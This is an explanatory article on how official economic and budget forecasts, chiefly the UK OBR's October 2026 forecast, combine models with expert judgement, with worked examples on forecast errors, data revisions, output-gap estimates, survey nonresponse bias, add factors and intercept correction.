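# Expert judgement in official budget and economic forecasts when data are poor

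## How an official forecast is made

An official economic forecast is a public body's published estimate of how an economy will develop, including output growth, inflation and unemployment. An official budget forecast uses those figures to estimate tax receipts, public spending and government borrowing. Forecasters prepare both with models, which are sets of equations that link economic variables, but they seldom publish a model's results unadjusted. Franses (2021), in *Modeling Judgment in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, writes the published figure as Y = M + E, where M is the model forecast and E is the adjustment the forecaster makes using expertise. Franses reports that staff at the CPB, the Dutch government's forecasting bureau, adjusted every forecast that came out of a model with more than 1,000 equations.

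### Who forecasts, and what depends on it

Finance ministries forecast because a government fixes tax rates and spending plans before the money comes in. Ministry staff typically start from a base case, update it with new data, and prepare final figures once ministers have agreed the budget measures. The OECD's *Objective economic assumptions* warns that large changes between the base case and the final version can damage the ministry's credibility in negotiations. Central banks forecast because a change in interest rates takes many months to affect inflation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty, forecasts to estimate how much a borrower needs and whether it can repay.

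Fiscal councils are a newer kind of public body, independent of ministers, that makes or checks official budget forecasts. The IMF's *Fiscal Council Dataset* lists 54 of them at the end of 2024, including the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Until 2010 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, was responsible for the official forecast. Now the OBR's three-member Budget Responsibility Committee makes the judgements and is responsible for the result.

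Those judgements influence large tax and spending decisions. The government has promised that by 2029-30 its receipts will cover its day-to-day spending, and the OBR decides whether it is on course. In March 2025 the OBR expected the government to meet this target with £10 billion to spare. That autumn, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) put the margin at £4 billion before any new policy and £22 billion after the tax rises and other measures in the November Budget. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, put the margin at £15 billion and the chance of meeting the target at 56 per cent. A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would add about £16 billion to borrowing, enough to eliminate the margin.

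### The models

Most finance ministries and fiscal councils that forecast in detail rely on a large system of equations. Some are accounting identities, which hold by definition. Others describe behaviour, such as how household spending depends on incomes, interest rates and wealth, and economists estimate these from past data. The OBR's main model, which the Treasury first built in 1970, is of this type and now has over 500 variables.

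General equilibrium models are built from theory. The modeller describes households and firms that plan ahead, lets prices and wages adjust until their plans are consistent with one another, and then works out how the model economy responds to random shocks. Many central banks keep such a model because it lets them trace how a policy change produces its effects, though the theory limits how closely the model can fit the data.

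A vector autoregression (VAR) uses very little theory. It predicts each of a handful of variables from the recent values of all of them. These models often do well over short horizons, but they give no economic explanation for their forecasts. The OBR says in *Forecasting the economy* (2011) that it tends to reserve them for particular puzzles that its main model explains badly.

The model forecast also depends on judgement. Modellers choose the variables, the years of data and the theory, and they choose what to leave out. The OBR's model, for example, has no equation for how the Bank of England sets interest rates, because the OBR thought the error from an imprecisely estimated rule would probably outweigh the gain in consistency. These choices differ from a forecaster's adjustments mainly in timing. Modellers make them in advance and they apply in every round, while forecasters decide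 on adjustments in each round. The useful question is therefore how much weight each source of information deserves, whether it is an estimated equation, a business survey, a market price or an experienced economist's reading of events.

### One round, from data to Budget

The OBR's forecast for the October 2026 Budget illustrates the stage at which those weights are settled. The Chancellor must normally give ten weeks' notice of a Budget, and on 31 July announced one for 28 October. Over the summer, OBR staff built a "pre-measures" forecast, which assumes that the government will do only what it has already announced.

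The OBR based its judgement on data. The official Labour Force Survey put unemployment at 4.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 5.2 per cent at the end of 2025. But the survey has known quality problems, and vacancies and recruiters' reports pointed to weak hiring, so the OBR gave weight to this wider evidence and forecast a small rise, to just above 5 per cent. For growth in the current quarter and the next, staff run several models on monthly output figures and business surveys. The committee then decides which models to trust and how far to correct for one-off events such as an extra bank holiday, as the OBR's *Real GDP growth* explains. The forecast also depends on its cut-off date. The October forecast was slightly below other forecasters' latest figures because it closed before unexpectedly strong growth data for July and August came out.

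The OBR next set the conditioning assumptions, which a forecast takes as given. It bases its assumptions about oil, gas and interest rates on financial market prices, and for the economy forecast it used their average over the ten working days to 19 August. Since the March forecast, conflict in the Middle East had raised the assumed oil price for 2026 and 2027 from 63 to 82 dollars a barrel, and the assumed Bank Rate, the Bank of England's policy rate, from 3.4 to 4.0 per cent. Using market prices keeps opinion out of the daily numbers, but choosing a rule takes judgement, and the OBR's choices have changed. In 2011 it assumed that the exchange rate would move to offset differences between UK and foreign interest rates, but in 2026 it assumed that the exchange rate would stay where it was. The choice of dates also matters. By the time the OBR finished its report, oil and gas prices for future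 delivery were close to their highest since the conflict began.

Forecasts are also conditional on government policy. Parliament requires the OBR to base its forecasts on stated policy, even where past governments have often changed course.

The committee then had to decide how much room the economy had to grow. Potential output is the output an economy can sustain without adding to inflation. The output gap is the distance of actual output from it:

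output gap = 100 × (actual output − potential output) / potential output

If actual output is 99 and potential output is 100, the output gap is −1 per cent and the economy has spare capacity. Nobody can observe potential output, so the OBR first estimates the gap from signs such as whether firms report idle capacity or trouble finding staff. It then infers potential output from that estimate and the official figure for actual output.

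The OBR has nine techniques for estimating the output gap. The simplest are statistical filters that draw a smooth trend through past output. The OBR trusts these least, because recent movements in output can affect the end of the trend too much and new data can change it substantially. It puts more weight on filters that also use inflation and unemployment. "No approach avoids the application of judgement", the OBR writes in *Potential output and the output gap*, adding that the answer cannot be verified even in hindsight. In October 2026 the committee settled on a gap of just over −1 per cent.

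The growth forecast depends heavily on that number. The OBR assumes that the Bank of England will set interest rates to bring output back to potential, and in this forecast the gap closes by 2031. Potential output grows by about 1½ per cent a year in the medium term. Closing a gap of a little over 1 per cent across four years adds roughly a quarter of a point a year, which gives the OBR's average growth forecast of about 1¾ per cent for the years after 2027. A committee that believed there was no spare capacity would have forecast less growth from the same data. The growth of potential output matters even more. It depends chiefly on productivity, and the OBR's past productivity forecasts have repeatedly been too optimistic.

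Staff then run the main model and adjust it. At any time some of its equations will fit the recent past badly. The forecaster has to work out why, and then decide whether the unexplained part will persist, grow or fade. This judgement usually enters the forecast as an add factor, a number added to one equation. In October 2026 the hard case was wages. After the energy price rise of 2022, workers won larger pay increases than the OBR had expected, and inflation lasted longer. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) records that it has since changed some of its inflation equations. It nevertheless assumed that wages would respond less to the 2026 shock than they had in 2022, because the output gap was −1.0 per cent at the start of the year, against +2.1 per cent in early 2022, and there were fewer than half as many vacancies for each unemployed person. This is reasonable, though it rests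 on a comparison with a single recent episode. Forecasters sometimes make no adjustment at all. The OBR thought that the Employment Rights Act 2025 would probably reduce potential output, but left the effect out of its forecast because its size was too uncertain to estimate.

Forecasters next use the model to check that the judgements fit together. If the committee raises its wage forecast, household incomes, company costs and prices have to move as well. The OBR describes the model as a "computational tool" and says that two forecasters using the same one could produce very different forecasts, but the model shows each of them what their own assumptions imply. In October 2026 the forecasts for household income and spending together implied that the saving rate would fall from about 5½ per cent in 2025 to just over ½ per cent in 2031. The OBR also had to justify that fall, and argued that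 households would save less to protect their spending while incomes were weak.

The OBR then turns the economic forecast into a budget forecast. It sends its figures for wages, profits, consumer spending, inflation and so on to the tax authority, the benefits ministry and other departments, whose officials run more than 350 separate models of individual taxes and spending lines. Committee members question the results, asking, for instance, whether a recent jump in receipts is temporary or permanent. In the 2025 round they often told departments to change a method or read recent data differently. The new borrowing figures feed back into the economic forecast, and the process may be repeated several times. In autumn 2025 the OBR produced three economy forecasts before adding the effects of new policy measures. In 2026 it closed the economy forecast on 8 September and sent the Chancellor the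 budget forecast ten days later.

From that point the Chancellor knew how much room there was and could choose policies to fit. The Treasury sent a first package on 25 September and a final list of measures large enough to affect the economy on 9 October. For each tax or welfare measure, the responsible department estimates the cost or yield, and the OBR negotiates until it can endorse the estimate as "reasonable and central", in the words of its *Forecast methodology*. The main dispute is often over how far taxpayers will change their behaviour to avoid a new tax. The committee also judges whether the package will change the economy. In October 2026 it decided that the extra borrowing was too small to justify changing its growth forecast.

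The OBR finalised the forecast on 22 October and published it six days later, as soon as the Chancellor had finished speaking. It drew bands around the central figures, calculated from the size of its past errors. It expected inflation of 3.4 per cent in 2027, and the bands implied a one-in-five chance of more than 4½ per cent.

### How wrong a forecast is

The outturn is the value that official statistics later record, and the forecast error is the outturn minus the forecast. Suppose that a forecaster predicts growth for four years, in per cent:

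| Year | Forecast | Outturn | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 6.25 |

The errors add up to −4, so the average error is −1. An average error other than zero is a bias, and here it means that growth came in one point below forecast on average. The squared errors add up to 9, their average is 2.25, and the square root of that is 1.5. This is the root mean squared error (RMSE). It is in the same units as growth, and a lower figure means a more accurate forecaster. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out and gives large misses more weight, so year 4 alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the squared total. If the forecaster had known about the bias and subtracted one point from every forecast, the RMSE would have fallen from 1.5 to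 about 1.1. The remaining errors go in both directions, so no constant correction can remove them.

In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024-25, but it borrowed £152 billion, £65 billion more. This was partly because inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected, and partly because a new government decided in autumn 2024 to spend more, which the forecast could not have included because it was tied to stated policy. The OBR prefers to call such gaps "forecast differences" and, as *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains, keeps the word "error" for genuine mistakes.

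To find out whether adjustments make forecasts more accurate, an analyst would compare the RMSE of the published forecasts with the RMSE of the model forecasts behind them, but often there is no record of both. The CPB had not kept its old model forecasts, so Franses and colleagues had to rerun earlier versions of the model to recover them. The OBR publishes its model's code, but the code will not reproduce the forecast without the committee's judgements. The IMF and the OECD usually publish forecasts without describing the model or the adjustment, so when a forecast is wrong, an outsider cannot tell which of the two caused the error.

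## What short, revised or missing data do to a model

Economists estimate a model's equations from past data and then feed in the latest figures to start the forecast. A short record makes the estimates imprecise, and a wrong or missing recent figure gives the forecast a wrong starting point. Forecasters can use the size of these errors to judge how far to trust the model before they adjust its forecast.

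### Short records

Suppose that a country's growth has averaged 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so that a typical year falls about that far from the average. The recorded average is only an estimate, because a different run of good and bad years would have produced a different one. If the years are independent of one another, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average is the standard error:

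standard error = standard deviation / √(number of years)

The standard error is 1.5/√8 = 0.53 points with eight years of data and 1.5/√30 = 0.27 with thirty. The true average will usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate, a range of about 1 to 3 per cent with eight years and 1.5 to 2.5 with thirty. Halving the error takes four times as many years, because the error falls with the square root of the number of years.

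Real years are not independent, because booms and slumps tend to last. If each year's growth has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous year's, the standard error of average growth over eight years rises from 0.53 to 0.69. Using the 32 quarterly figures instead adds almost nothing, because average growth over the period depends only on output at the start and the end.

An imprecise estimate of average growth matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. In a forecast for next year, most of the error comes from that year's own ups and downs, so the typical error is about 1.6 percentage points with eight years of data and 1.5 with thirty. Budget forecasts often look five years ahead. Over that period the ups and downs partly cancel, but a mistake about the average repeats every year, so the typical error in the level of output after five years is 4.3 per cent with eight years of data and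 3.6 per cent with thirty.

Larger models need even more data. A VAR with five variables and four past quarters of each has 21 coefficients in every equation. Eight years of quarterly data leave 28 usable observations to estimate them, so the equation will fit the past closely and forecast badly. Forecasters can use older data, at the risk of including years before a structural break, or add outside information about which coefficients are plausible.

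### Figures that change

Statistical offices publish early estimates and revise them later. Each published version of a series is a data vintage, and the figures for the most recent periods in any vintage are the least settled because they have been revised the fewest times. *Real-Time Perceptions of Historical GDP Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2023) reports that until 2018 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, published its first estimate of quarterly GDP about 27 days after the quarter ended, with 44 per cent of the sample. It now waits about 40 days and has more data. Revisions follow as late returns come in and as statisticians reconcile separate measures of output, income and spending.

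These revisions can be large. Galvão and Mitchell compared successive ONS estimates of annual growth with the figure the ONS published three years after the first. For quarters between 2007 and 2015, the root mean squared error was 1.27 percentage points for the first estimate, 0.84 for the eighth quarterly estimate and 0.42 for the twelfth. In early 2012, official figures showed the UK entering a second recession soon after the financial crisis, but the ONS revised the figures in 2013 and they no longer showed one.

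Errors in the data carry through a model into its forecasts. If an equation predicts next quarter's growth as a constant plus half of this quarter's, an error of one percentage point in this quarter's figure puts an error of half a point into the forecast. Tests can hide this problem when they use today's version of the historical data, which gives the model more accurate starting figures than any forecaster had at the time. The model then looks more accurate than it would have been in use. A fair test uses the version of the data that was available on each forecast date.

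Some revisions are predictable. UK growth figures have tended to be revised up, so a forecaster can add the average past revision to the latest figure. *How Data Revisions and Uncertainty Affect Monetary Policy* (Lubik and Titcomb, 2026) found that revisions to most key US series have become smaller over time, but that for some series the differences between first and final figures are not random.

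Revisions also change estimates of things that nobody measures directly. Between March and November 2025, revised data raised the OBR's estimate of potential output in 2024 by 0.6 per cent. The OBR calculates potential output from measured output and its estimate of the output gap. If measured output is 100 and the gap is −1 per cent, estimated potential output is 101.0. If statisticians then raise measured output to 100.6 and the OBR keeps the same gap, the estimate rises by the full 0.6 to 101.6, although the economy's prospects may be no better.

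A forecast's measured error also depends on which release of the data it is compared with. For its 2026 evaluation, the OBR took economic outturns from the ONS release of 12 February 2026. The same forecasts would have different errors against the first published figures or those published in 2030.

### The end of the sample

Output-gap estimates change a great deal even when past data are not revised. Potential output is a kind of trend, and a trend is easier to estimate in the middle of a series than at its end. Suppose output is 100, 102, 104 and 106 in the first four years, then falls to 104 in the fifth. In year 5, an economist fits a straight line through the five figures and treats it as potential output, then repeats the exercise two years later.

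| Data used | Year 6 | Year 7 | Estimated gap in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 only | – | – | −1.5% |
| Years 1 to 7, output recovers | 108 | 110 | −2.2% |
| Years 1 to 7, output stagnates | 104 | 104 | 0.0% |

Output in year 5 is 104 in every row. If output later recovers, year 5 was a slump, but if it stagnates, the trend had already slowed and year 5 was normal. The economist cannot tell which in year 5, when a central bank or finance ministry needs the answer.

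Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested how reliable early estimates of the US output gap are. They applied eight standard methods to every quarter from 1965 to 1997, using only the data published by that quarter, and compared the results with estimates made from the data of early 2000. To separate the causes of the differences, they also ran each method on the 2000 data cut off at the quarter in question. Differences between these estimates and the real-time ones come from data revisions. The remaining differences from the final estimates come from adding data for later quarters.

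For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. For five, the first estimate had the wrong sign more than 40 per cent of the time. All eight underestimated the gap at the peaks of booms. Most of the error came from estimating the trend at the end of the sample rather than from data revisions, so perfect data would not have made the estimates reliable.

Adding inflation data did not help either. High inflation ought to reveal an overheated economy, but economists must estimate the coefficients of the extra equation from the same short history. When Orphanides and van Norden allowed for uncertainty about the coefficients, the standard error of the estimated output gap in one pair of models was 2.5 points without the inflation equation and 8.8 points with it. This is a reason for caution about the OBR's preference for filters that use inflation and unemployment,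 though the two inflation models in the study did not include unemployment.

Orphanides and van Norden applied their methods mechanically, and a skilled forecaster might do better. But they cite estimates by Federal Reserve staff, who did use judgement. Revisions to those estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had a root mean square of 2.8 points, larger than the 2.4-point standard deviation of the output gap itself. The OBR's October 2026 estimate of −1 per cent is small compared with errors of that size. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?*, a paper from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London, partially defends such estimates, arguing that an inaccurate one can still be useful if it comes with a range that fairly reflects its uncertainty and the later figure falls inside that range.

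### A survey that too few people answer

The UK Labour Force Survey supplies the unemployment rate, but its response rate fell from 47.6 per cent in mid-2013 to 14.6 per cent a decade later (Thomas 2026, *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable*). The ONS suspended its survey-based labour market publications in October 2023, resumed them in February 2024, and withdrew their status as accredited official statistics.

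Low response does two kinds of damage. It shrinks the sample, which makes estimates less precise, and it biases them if the people who answer differ from those who do not. The size of the bias is

bias = share who do not answer × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who do not)

With a response rate of 25 per cent, the survey understates the employment rate by 0.75 points if the rate is one point higher among people who do not answer. Interviewing more households at the same response rate does not reduce this bias. The ONS weights the answers by age, sex, place and housing tenure, but this removes the bias only to the extent that those characteristics explain who answers.

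The ONS's quality update of July 2026 reports that the Labour Force Survey has recovered mainly in sample size. The survey had about 80,000 individual records in the first quarter of 2026, 36,000 more than at its low point in 2023, partly because the ONS had approached more households. Sampling error in the employment rate had returned to its pre-pandemic range, but the unemployment rate was still less precise than before the pandemic.

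To measure the bias, the ONS matched survey records with the payroll data that employers send to the tax authority. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey and administrative data*, report that weighting the survey to fit the payroll data would raise the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points. It would lower the rate at the height of the pandemic and barely change it in 2025. Unemployment would change much less. The ONS calls the work a proof of concept and has not revised its official figures.

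A bias that changes over time is harder for a forecaster to allow for than a constant one. As the survey improves and more people with jobs answer it, it shows employment growth that may not have happened. In the three months to August 2026 it counted 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while the payroll data showed 92,000 fewer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). The ONS regards the payroll data as the better guide to the number of employees, but they leave out the self-employed and cannot show whether someone without a job is looking for one.

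The count of people claiming unemployment-related benefits is also a flawed measure, because it moves when the rules change. A new earnings threshold added about 120,000 claimants in summer 2024 (ONS quality update, April 2026). In November 2026 the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6 per cent while the number of claimants rose, which prompted the MP Chris Curtis to write *We don't know how many people are unemployed* (2026).

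Poor labour market data affect more of a model than its unemployment rate. Economists use unemployment to estimate the output gap and forecast wages, and hours worked to calculate productivity. In May 2026 a staffing error left the ONS with too few telephone interviewers, so it reused some missing households' answers from three months before. It simulated the effect 10,000 times on each of three earlier periods and found that headline rates rarely moved by more than 0.1 points. Average hours moved slightly more, perhaps because the missing interviews fell in a holiday period and the older answers did not.

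The ONS plans to move its headline figures to a new, mainly online survey in November 2027 if the evidence supports it (McKeown and Lambert, 2026, *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*). If it does, forecasters will have to join two series that may not match.

### A month with no data

The US federal government partly shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not carry out its household survey for October, so there is no US unemployment rate for that month. The survey's response rate had already fallen from 90 per cent in 2013 to below 70 per cent by 2024, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026). The Bureau did not collect most consumer prices for October either. It could still gather the October payroll figures late because employers keep records, whereas households cannot reliably recall what they were doing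 in a particular week a month or two earlier.

Forecasters turned to substitutes. State governments kept publishing figures on new claims for unemployment benefit, which economists added up to get national totals, and private payroll companies released their own counts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published estimates of the unemployment rate that combined private and public sources.

Statistical methods can estimate a single missing month well once the next month's figure arrives. Suppose the unemployment rate moves at random, usually by about 0.15 percentage points a month. A forecaster who knows only September's rate can estimate October's with a typical error of 0.15 and November's with one of 0.21. Once November's figure is out, the best estimate for October is the midpoint of the September and November rates, with a typical error of 0.11.

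The harm came earlier, while the data were still missing. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates on 10 December, six days before the Bureau published the November unemployment rate. The values used to fill a gap can also distort later figures. For part of its rent index, the Bureau in effect assumed no change in October, which held down measured annual inflation until the following spring. A model that used those figures without adjustment would have treated the effect of that assumption as a real slowdown in inflation.

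### Low-income countries

Low-income countries often have all these problems at once. Many publish GDP only once a year and many months late, and a consistent series may go back only to the last overhaul of the national accounts. Ghana's overhaul in 2010 raised measured GDP by about 60 per cent, and Nigeria's in 2014 raised it by 89 per cent. Actual incomes had not changed, but debt and tax revenue looked much smaller relative to GDP.

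A ministry that prepares its 2027 budget late in 2026 may have a settled GDP figure for 2024, a provisional one for 2025 and none for 2026, so it has to estimate the recent past before it can forecast. Staff usually work sector by sector in a spreadsheet, using data that arrive sooner, such as rainfall and planted area for the harvest, production plans for mining, cement sales for construction and customs receipts for trade.

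IMF teams often work in a similar way and check the result with financial programming, which relies mainly on accounting identities. Suppose the team expects real growth of 5 per cent and inflation of 7 per cent, so that the money value of GDP grows by about 12 per cent. If people hold money in a steady proportion to their spending, a money stock of 100 will grow by 12. The banking system's foreign assets and its domestic lending must together rise by the same amount. If the country needs to add 4 to its foreign reserves, lending can rise by 8. If private firms need 5 of that, the government can borrow 3 from the banks.

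The identities guarantee only that the numbers are consistent with each other. The growth rate, the inflation rate and the steady demand for money come from the team's judgement, perhaps with help from a simple equation. Expert judgement supplies most of the forecast in these countries, so there may be no separate model forecast to measure an adjustment against.

### What past revisions can measure

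Where a long record of revisions exists, simple statistics can give some idea of how far a new figure might be revised, without any judgement. Galvão and Mitchell tested this against the ranges published by the Bank of England, which unusually cover past as well as future growth. The nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee set these ranges using both models and judgement. In February 2018 the ONS put annual growth at 1.5 per cent for the last quarter of 2017. The committee's range implied a 95 per cent chance that the figure would eventually settle between −0.7 and 3.7 per cent, so it was not certain that the economy had grown.

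The rival method was a rule that anyone could apply. For each quarter, Galvão and Mitchell calculated the average and standard deviation of the revisions since 1983 that were known at the time. They added the average to the latest official figure and centred a normal distribution with that standard deviation on the result. Then they checked how often the figure published three years after the first estimate fell inside each method's 68 per cent range. For a perfectly calibrated method, it would do so 68 per cent of the time.

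| Official estimate | Inside the committee's range | Inside the rule's range |
|---|---|---|
| First | 68% | 61% |
| Sixth | 74% | 55% |
| Twelfth | 97% | 87% |

The rule's ranges were somewhat too narrow for recent figures, and both methods' ranges were too wide for older ones. On a score that rewards ranges for being both narrow and right, the rule did 5 to 8 per cent worse than the committee for the first seven estimates, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The rule did significantly better for the ninth to twelfth estimates, but this advantage faded when Galvão and Mitchell judged both methods against figures published a year later. The rule, which relies on a list of past revisions, therefore came close to matching the committee, but the test could not have detected a modest difference between them with only about thirty quarters to compare.

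More elaborate statistical methods did not improve on the rule. A model that let the size of revisions vary over time fitted the past better but was clearly less accurate when Galvão and Mitchell used it as a forecaster would have. Using only the last five years of revisions did not help either.

The rule can measure only errors that statisticians later correct. If people who never answer a survey differ from those who do, and nobody finds out, the revisions will not correct for the difference. Galvão and Mitchell call this permanent uncertainty, and suggest that the committee's wide ranges for older data may be an attempt to allow for it.

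The rule also assumes that future revisions will resemble past ones. Both methods became much less accurate in the recession of 2008–09, but the committee's ranges deteriorated less and distinguished better between likely and unlikely outcomes. That is some evidence that judgement adds most when the economy departs from its usual pattern, though it comes from a single recession.

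## Adjusting a model by hand

To keep their figures consistent, forecasters who disagree with a model normally change one of its equations and solve the whole model again.

### An add factor and its effects

Suppose that a small model has one equation for wage growth, w, and one for inflation, p, both in per cent a year:

w = 2 + 0.5p

p = 0.5 + 0.5w

Pay rises faster when prices do, and firms pass part of their wage costs on to customers. Only one pair of figures satisfies both equations, wage growth of 3 per cent and inflation of 2 per cent, and this is the model forecast. Now suppose that recent pay deals are higher than the wage equation can explain. The forecaster adds 0.6 to it:

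w = 2 + 0.5p + 0.6

The 0.6 is the add factor. If inflation stayed at 2 per cent, wages would grow by 3.6 per cent. But faster wage growth raises inflation to 2.3 per cent, which raises wage growth again, and the increases get smaller until the model settles at wage growth of 3.8 per cent and inflation of 2.4 per cent.

The adjustment to wage growth is therefore 0.8 points, although the add factor is 0.6. The adjustment to inflation is 0.4 points, even though the forecaster did not change its equation. Anyone who sees only the model forecast and the published one cannot tell which equation the forecaster changed.

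Forecasters can also choose the forecast first and work out the add factor that produces it. If they trust a pay survey that points to wage growth of 3.5 per cent, they can solve the equations backwards and find that they need an add factor of 0.375. They can do this for any wage forecast they like.

### Reasons for using one

Most models run on quarterly data, while many statistics come out monthly or daily. Suppose that consumer spending was 100 in each month of the second quarter and 101 in July and August. Spending then grows by 1 per cent in the third quarter if September is also 101, and by 0.7 per cent if September falls back to 100. A model with data only to June might forecast 0.4 per cent. Forecasters can use an add factor for that quarter to bring in the newer figures. McNees (1990), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that adjustments helped most often with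 short-term interest rates, which forecasters can see long before a quarterly model includes them.

Forecasters also know about events that the model leaves out. Suppose the government will raise value added tax from 20 to 22 per cent next April, and the model's price equation has no tax term. The forecaster has to guess how much of the increase shops will pass on. If they pass on all of it, the prices of taxed goods rise by 1.22/1.20 − 1, or 1.7 per cent. If those goods make up half of consumer spending, the price level rises by 0.8 per cent. For twelve months, the forecaster adds 0.8 points to the model's forecast of annual inflation.

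Forecasters may also adjust an equation after a run of errors in one direction. If the equation is sound and its errors are independent, each error is as likely to be positive as negative. The chance that four in a row share a sign is then one in eight, and the chance for six is one in 32. A long run suggests that something has changed. A forecaster who thinks the cause will last can add the average of the recent errors to the equation.

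Finally, the forecaster may distrust an equation because its coefficients come from too few years, or from years when policy was different. The OBR's assumption in October 2026 that wages would respond less to an energy shock than they had in 2022 was partly a judgement of this kind. Such judgements are the hardest to check, because the forecaster is replacing part of the equation with an opinion instead of correcting a measured error.

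### Structural breaks and intercept correction

A lasting change in an average, a trend or a relationship can produce a long run of errors with the same sign. Take a model of growth in which each period's figure depends on the last one:

y(t) = 1 + 0.5y(t−1) + error

Without errors, growth that starts at 2 stays at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the mean is 2. If the true intercept, the constant at the start of the equation, falls from 1 to 0.5, the mean falls to 1 and growth settles there. A forecaster who still uses the old model then predicts 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 for the next period, then 1.75, then 1.875 and so on back to 2. Each later round of forecasts from the old model will show the same recovery while growth stays at 1.

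The residual is the outturn minus the value the equation gives from the previous period's actual figure. Here it is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, the same as the change in the intercept. An intercept correction adds this −0.5 to the equation at every future step, which the forecaster can do without knowing what caused the fall. The forecast for the next period becomes 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 1, and it stays at 1 from then on. The correction also works straight after the break. Growth in that period is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 and the old model gives 2, so the residual is already −0.5.

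Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, proved the general result for systems with many variables. If the intercepts shifted once, before the forecast began, and nothing else changed, then adding the latest residual at every step gives forecasts without bias. They also considered other ways to use the residual, which give different forecasts in the example:

| Use of the residual of −0.5 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
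|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| Add it to the equation at every step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add it to the equation at step 1 only | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Add it to the equation, halving it each step | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.69 |
| Add it to each finished forecast | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.44 |

If the mean has fallen permanently, only the constant correction is right. If the cause is fading, halving the correction at each step may be better, and if the cause was a strike that has ended, the forecaster should add nothing. The forecaster cannot tell from a single residual which of these is true, and so still has to choose a correction even when using a mechanical rule.

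The correction makes the forecast worse if nothing has changed and the last residual, e(T), was only noise with variance σ². Without the correction, the error one step ahead is next period's noise, e(T+1), which also has variance σ². With it, the forecast carries the old noise forward and the error becomes e(T+1) − e(T). The two terms are independent, so the variance doubles to 2σ² and the RMSE rises by 41 per cent.

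The forecaster has to weigh this added noise against the bias that the correction removes. If the intercept has shifted by d, the average squared error is σ² + d² without the correction and 2σ² with it, so the correction helps only when the size of the shift exceeds the typical noise, σ. In the example, d is −0.5. If σ is 0.3, correcting lowers the average squared error from 0.34 to 0.18, but if σ is 1, correcting raises it from 1.25 to 2. The same threshold applies at longer horizons, because the model multiplies the shift and the carried-over noise by the same amount.

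Using the average of the last four residuals cuts the one-step variance from 2σ² to 1.25σ². But the average responds more slowly to a break, since it contains only a quarter of the shift one period later.

Poor data make the latest residual even noisier. The ONS has revised its first estimates of growth so much that a residual of half a point calculated from one of them is weak evidence that anything has changed.

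### Robust forecasting devices

Some forecasting methods adapt to a break without a separate correction. They answer a weakness that most large models share. These models contain equations that pull a variable back towards a long-run relationship, such as a normal ratio of household spending to income:

change in x(T+1) = g + a × [gap(T) − m]

Here x is the logarithm of spending, g is its normal growth, gap(T) is spending's current distance from income, and m is the normal value of that distance. If a is −0.1, a tenth of any departure from normal disappears each period. Economists call this equilibrium correction. When m itself changes, the model keeps forecasting a return to a relationship that no longer exists.

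Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, shows that after a break, forecasts from these models tend to move in the opposite direction to the data, and that they keep doing so long afterwards if nobody changes the model. Clements and Hendry give the example of models of UK wages, prices and unemployment, estimated on data up to 1979 and used to forecast the 1980s. Those with a long-run relationship tended to fail badly, while a model of only the changes in these variables forecast satisfactorily.

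Hendry examines two replacements. The simpler one repeats the latest growth rate:

change in x(T+1) = change in x(T)

It has no g or m to go wrong, and the latest growth rate already reflects every influence on x, including those the modeller left out. The other replacement, the differenced model, keeps the economics:

change in x(T+1) = change in x(T) + a × [gap(T) − gap(T−1)]

The differenced model uses the latest growth rate in place of g and the previous gap in place of m. Subtracting the original equation's value for period T from the outturn and adding the difference to its forecast for T+1 cancels g and m and gives the same formula. The differenced model's forecast is thus the original model's forecast plus its last residual, with the same doubling of the noise variance. Neither replacement helps with a break that happens after the forecaster has published.

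Hendry tested them on UK money holdings. After a change in the law in 1984, banks could pay interest on current accounts, which made it cheaper to hold money there. An existing model measured the cost of holding money by market interest rates alone, and it forecast a large fall during the biggest sustained rise on record. Hendry compared 20 one-quarter-ahead forecasts of the growth of real money holdings, from mid-1984 to mid-1989:

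| Method | Average error (points) | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Original model, differenced | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Model including the new interest rate | 0.06 | 1.14 |
| Model including the new interest rate, differenced | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| Latest growth rate repeated | under 0.001 | 2.25 |
| Average growth over the last year | −0.07 | 1.8 |

Differencing removed most of the forecast error caused by the new law, without using any knowledge of it. But the model that included the new interest rate was by far the most accurate, and differencing made it less accurate. A forecaster who had read the law and worked out its effect could have done better than any of the automatic methods. The test slightly overstates the models' accuracy because Hendry used actual interest rates and inflation for the quarter being forecast.

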